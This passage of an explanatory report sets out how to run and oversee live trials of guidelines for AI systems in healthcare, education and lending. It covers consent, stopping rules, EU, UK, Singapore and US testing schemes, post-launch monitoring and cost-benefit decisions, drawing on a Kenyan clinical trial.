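This trial would detect only mistakes in applying the bank's existing policy. Someone refused under a policy that unfairly disadvantages their group could receive a complete and accurate letter and still have no grounds for appeal. The bank would need to test the policy separately, using the measure of fairness it chose at the start.

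## How to protect people during a test and act on the result

Anyone who runs a live test of a guideline has to justify leaving some people without it and decide beforehand what evidence would end the test early. The risk to those people varies. A refused borrower who gets the less helpful of two letters can still appeal, but a patient in the comparison group of a drug-dosing trial may suffer an injury that following the guideline would have prevented.

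### When it is acceptable to withhold a safeguard

Medical researchers justify random assignment by equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which option is better for the people in the trial. Individual doctors can have firm opinions, as long as experts in the field disagree with one another or don't know.

Many AI guidelines meet this standard. Giving hints before answers lowered college students' test scores in one trial, and people with a weak moral identity made less ethical decisions when they had to answer ethical questions. A rule that pharmacists must check every dose takes time away from other patients. But software that blocks a tenfold overdose doesn't need a trial, because the danger is obvious and the block has almost no downside. The hospital can turn on the block for everyone and test only what is in doubt, such as whether pharmacists should also write a reason when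 they accept an unusual dose.

Everyone in the trial should keep the protections that the law, professional standards and the organisation's own rules already give them. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers in the comparison group kept the record system, clinical guidelines and sources of information they had before. Removing an existing check needs a stronger case than withholding a new one, even if both trials would compare the same two arrangements, because other staff may have come to rely on the existing check and become less careful themselves.

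People with no stake in the result should approve the plan and monitor the data. An ethics committee in Kenya approved the trial, and Agweyu and colleagues had to report serious adverse events to an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if the AI proved effective, because it only advised clinicians. They acknowledge that uncertainty about safety remains, partly because they did not define in advance how much extra harm the trial would need to rule out.

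A stopping rule must account for repeated looks at the data. If researchers test a guideline that has no effect, check the data five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of a false positive. A common solution is to stop early for benefit only if the result passes a much stricter threshold, such as 0.1%.

The trial with 20,800 patients per group is designed to detect a fall in harm from 2.0% to 1.5%. If the guideline has that effect, the result halfway through will pass the 5% threshold about half the time, but the 0.1% threshold only about one time in ten. With the 0.1% threshold, the trial will therefore usually continue, which gives a more accurate estimate but leaves the comparison group without the guideline for longer. The safety board can use a looser threshold for signs of harm, because a needless pause does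 less damage than a missed danger. It should also investigate any death or serious injury that the guideline may have caused, regardless of the statistical results.

### Consent for individuals, clinics and classes

The Kenyan researchers asked both officers and patients for consent. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) refused. The researchers excluded 570 patients whose officers had not agreed to take part. They also excluded people who couldn't consent because of impaired mental capacity and those who needed emergency stabilisation. Excluding people in these last two groups protected them from research they hadn't agreed to, but it also means the trial provides little evidence about how the AI affects them.

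Individual consent is harder to arrange when a whole ward or class adopts a rule. A patient can refuse to let researchers use their data, but can't easily opt out of the way the ward's pharmacists work. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for cluster-randomised trials, lets an ethics committee waive individual consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. A trial comparing two review screens might qualify, but a trial that removed a check on dangerous drugs would not. Even with a waiver, the hospital can put up notices, explain the trial to anyone who asks and let people withdraw their data.

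A head teacher or clinic manager can give permission for the site to take part, but the Ottawa Statement says they should not consent on behalf of the people there. A head teacher or manager who wants the AI to succeed may also misjudge the risk.

Children usually need a parent's or guardian's consent, and older children should also agree for themselves, as patients aged 12 to 18 did in Kenya. In a school, someone other than the teacher who marks their work should ask children to take part, and any child who declines should still get a proper lesson. Researchers running a trial like the Turkish one, in which an ordinary chatbot set students back, should offer catch-up lessons to any group that falls behind and keep the trial's results out of final grades.

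Companies may object that they change their products every week without asking anyone. If a bank can give all its customers a new chatbot overnight, it seems odd to require permission for giving it to half of them and measuring the result. People do tend to judge the two differently. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer and colleagues found that people often disapproved of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they had no objection to giving everyone either one.

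The objection is a good argument for testing more product changes, since an untested change exposes more people and teaches the company less, but it is a weaker argument against consent. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds for a week to see whether this changed what they posted. The published study drew heavy criticism because the company had not specifically asked for their consent. A practice isn't acceptable just because a company does it often, and the risk to customers matters more than whether the company calls the change an experiment. A bank could reasonably compare two wordings of a menu without asking, but it should get independent review and tell customers before it withholds a warning about expensive debt.

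### Designs that put fewer people at risk

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital can record the doses an LLM would have recommended, while doctors prescribe as usual. Pharmacists can later review the recorded recommendations, half of them with the new guideline and half without it, and researchers can count the errors they catch. The trial can't show whether the guideline prevents injuries, because the recommendations never reach a patient. The hospital also needs a plan for cases where the AI flags a real danger that the doctors have missed. Someone should look at urgent alerts the same day, even if this means the trial is no longer fully silent.

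The next stage can use a safety net, in which a second pharmacist checks every dose in both groups before a nurse gives it. Suppose the LLM makes 300 unsafe recommendations in each group:

| | Without the guideline | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first pharmacist | 120 | 75 |
| Caught by the second pharmacist | 108 | 68 |
| Reach a patient | 12 | 7 |

Researchers can measure the guideline's effect from the first row, where the gap is 45 errors, while only 19 errors reach patients across both groups. The main weakness is that the first pharmacist may check less carefully if they know a colleague will review their work. Researchers can look for this by planting errors before and after the second check begins.

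A hospital can also start with a few wards and low-risk drugs, then expand only if the safety board agrees. This delays the test's result, but a fault in the software will affect dozens of patients instead of thousands.

### The EU's rules on supervised testing

Regulators now offer several ways to test AI under supervision. Most were designed to help companies bring products to market, so they don't necessarily show whether a guideline works.

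The EU's AI Act has two main routes for testing. One is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states. Under *Art. 57* of the Act, the authorities help companies identify risks and judge how effective their safeguards are in relation to legal obligations. This tests conformity with the law, though a sandbox plan could also include a comparison group.

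The other route, testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, became available on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. It originally covered the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as marking students' work and judging creditworthiness. The July amendment extended it to AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, although those products' own testing rules still apply.

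Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to submit a plan describing the test's aims, methods, population and monitoring. If the national authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit authorisation. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. That is long enough for the trial of loan refusal letters, but not for most tests of mortgage decisions.

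Participants must give informed consent beforehand, and the EU AI Act's *Article 61* makes no exception for tests that assign whole classes or branches. The provider must explain how to ask for the AI's decision to be reversed, and participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. *Article 60* also lets them ask for their personal data to be deleted, and it requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's output. A hospital can't take back an injection the way a bank can reconsider a refused loan, so somebody must be able to reject a dangerous recommendation before a nurse acts on it. *Recital 141* adds that vulnerable groups need their own safeguards.

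The Act defines this kind of testing as a way to gather reliable data and verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. It doesn't require a comparison group, but the provider can include one in the plan. Only providers can use this route, and only before they put the system on the market or into service. So a hospital that wants to compare two review rules for software it already uses would normally have to rely on ordinary research ethics and data protection law instead.

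### Schemes in the UK, Singapore and the US

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI with real customers. *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describes three phases. First, the firm and the FCA discuss the system and its risks. Next, they examine the firm's plans for testing and monitoring. The firm then monitors the system in live use against the agreed risks and measures. The scheme is exploratory and doesn't provide an audit or technical certification. The FCA may give a firm individual guidance or modify a requirement, which could make the firm less afraid of what a test might reveal.

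The FCA (2026) selected eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and they began testing in April. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, slightly later than the terms had indicated. According to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the scheme's aims include exploring ways to evaluate the impact of AI, but the terms don't mention a comparison group. The regulator could add one cheaply by asking each firm to switch on one safeguard for a random half of its customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) already gives examples of good and poor practice that draw on the scheme. These can help other firms decide what to test, but they don't measure the effects of those practices.

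The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. In its pilot, companies and the regulator worked on problems such as detecting false statements in AI-written text and monitoring a device after launch. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology agency ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Both schemes are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark because they examine particular products and their settings. Neither was set up to compare people's outcomes with and without a guideline.

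In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies in the US had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit of internal controls can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether those procedures prevent harm. The audits would be more useful if the auditors could also see the results of the companies' internal experiments, including the failures.

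| Scheme | What it mainly checks | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Risks and safeguards against legal duties | Optional |
| EU real-world testing | Conformity with the AI Act in live use | Optional |
| FCA's AI Live Testing | Performance against agreed risks and measures | Not in the terms |
| MHRA's AI Airlock | Regulatory problems with particular medical devices | Not part of the basic design |
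| Singapore's pilot | Outputs of particular applications | Not part of the basic design |
| US outside auditors | Companies' internal controls | None announced |

### Monitoring after launch

A guideline that passed its trial can stop working later. Responses in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describe two causes, which are data drift, when the cases a model deals with become less like those it learned from, and suppliers' unannounced model updates. Reviewers can also pay less attention once the AI has been right for months.

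Incident reports and complaints can reveal unexpected harms but will miss many others, so the organisation should also check a random sample of outputs. Suppose errors affect 4% of an LLM's discharge notes and the hospital checks 200 notes a month. It expects to find about 8 notes with errors. Finding 17 or more would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 200, so 17 is a sensible trigger for an investigation. But if the error rate rose to only 6%, a single month's check would reach that trigger only about one time in ten, so the hospital should also look at totals over several months. It should regularly plant errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

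The EU's Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include a monitoring plan. Under the amendment, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to high-risk uses in education and lending. The rules for AI in medical devices follow on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore use an older credit model for years outside the Act's high-risk rules, so its own monitoring matters more.

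A new trial after every software update would be impossible. A rough calculation can show which updates matter for a review rule:

injuries prevented = outputs × share that are unsafe × extra share caught because of the rule × share of missed errors that injure someone

Suppose an LLM recommends 100,000 doses a year and 2% are unsafe. Suppose also that the rule helps pharmacists catch an extra 20% of the unsafe doses, and that one in ten missed errors injures a patient. The rule then prevents 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 40 injuries a year. If a new model makes a quarter as many errors, the rule prevents 10. If the hospital had decided that the extra work was worthwhile only for preventing at least 20 injuries a year, it should now test a lighter rule, such as checking only high-risk drugs.

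The kind of change determines what the hospital needs to repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Edited instructions or a minor model update | Conformity tests |
| New model or supplier | Conformity tests and planted errors, plus a live trial if the number or type of errors has changed enough to affect the decision |
| New review screen, fewer staff or less time per case | Planted errors, plus a live trial if reviewers catch clearly fewer |
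| New group of patients or a riskier use | Conformity tests and a new live trial |
| Different wording that changes who must do what | A new live trial |

Conformity tests alone aren't enough after a major model change, because better-written errors may be harder for people to spot even if there are fewer of them.

### Whether to keep, revise or drop a guideline

The decision should rest on the smallest worthwhile benefit, which the organisation sets before the test. A simple version is:

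smallest worthwhile benefit = cost of the guideline per 1,000 people / value of preventing one harm

The cost includes staff time as well as software. The organisation then compares the whole confidence interval with this figure.

| 95% confidence interval for the benefit | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above the smallest worthwhile benefit | Keep the guideline |
| Includes the smallest worthwhile benefit | Keep it provisionally if it is cheap, easy to withdraw and unlikely to cause serious harm; otherwise test it again before wider use |
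| Entirely below it | Revise the guideline if people didn't follow it or the safeguard broke down; otherwise drop it |
| Entirely below zero, so the guideline does harm | Withdraw it immediately |

A revised guideline needs its own test. Organisations should also limit how many versions they test, because testing five useless versions at the usual 5% level gives about a 12% chance that at least one will seem beneficial.

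Some burdens don't fit into a cost figure. A rule might prevent injuries overall but make patients who need an interpreter wait much longer, so the organisation should set a separate limit on how much worse off any group can be. The organisation also can't drop a guideline that the law requires, or one that protects a right, just because it doesn't improve health or profits. It can still test different ways of carrying out the guideline.

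The Kenyan trial shows how much the uncertainty matters. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the model cost US$0.04 per patient to run, or $40 per 1,000 patients, and led to 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000. That works out at $8 per failure avoided, but the interval around the estimate of 5 runs from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that avoiding a failure is worth $50.

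| Change in failures per 1,000 patients | Model cost per failure avoided | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fewer | $3.08 | $610 |
| 5 fewer | $8.00 | $210 |
| 1 more | None avoided | −$90 |

Quoting $8 without the interval would be misleading, since the clinics might be paying $40 for one extra failure. At $50 per failure, the smallest worthwhile benefit is 0.8 fewer failures per 1,000 (40/50). The interval includes that figure, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the tool is worth its cost. Because the tool is cheap to run and has shown no safety signal, the clinics could reasonably keep it provisionally while a larger study takes place.

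The running cost leaves out software development, training and support. If the full cost were $0.50 per patient, the cost per failure avoided would rise to $100, and the smallest worthwhile benefit would rise to 10 fewer failures per 1,000, twice the best estimate of the benefit. The AI may also save money, because spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with it (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), which would more than cover the model's running cost. However, the researchers did this analysis after the trial and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made. They also warn that this result may change once the total cost of ownership is known.

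The biggest burden of a guideline may be the staff time it takes. Suppose officers need 30 seconds to explain their response to each red alert, as the rule requires, and 35% of visits trigger one. They would spend 175 minutes on explanations per 1,000 visits. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes, so the clinics would lose the time for about 16 consultations. If other patients would go unseen as a result, the rule has to prevent enough harm to make up for that.

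### A shared register of evidence

Few hospitals, schools or banks can on their own run a trial large enough to settle such questions. In education, the What Works Clearinghouse offers a model for sharing the work. Its reviewers give their highest rating to well-run randomised trials that don't lose too many participants. Studies that compare similar groups without randomisation can get a lower rating, and studies with no credible comparison don't qualify as evidence of effect.

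In a register for AI guidelines, each entry should also give the guideline's exact wording, the safeguard, the model version, what the comparison group had, how many people followed the guideline and how much staff time it took. Conformity, compliance and outcomes should have separate fields, so that readers don't take 500 passed technical tests as evidence that 500 patients were protected.

Organisations should register a trial, including its measures and failure threshold, before it starts. Otherwise they could report only their successes. A common format would also make results easier to combine. Five clinic networks with 4,200 patients per group could together reach the 20,800 needed for the trial described earlier, provided they tested the same rule and measured harm the same way.

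The Kenyan researchers have made a good start on this kind of openness. They published the AI's instructions and promised to deposit anonymised data and analysis code in a public repository within 12 months of publication. Others can also request a working copy of the system, for a set-up fee of US$700 and up to $500 a month for hosting.

Legal risk may make banks and AI companies less willing to share results. The register could let them report results without naming the site, while independent reviewers check the original data in confidence. It should also mark a result as out of date when a major change in the model or the work casts doubt on it. A finding about GPT-4o from 2025 can suggest what to test on a 2027 model, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as proof that the same rule still works.
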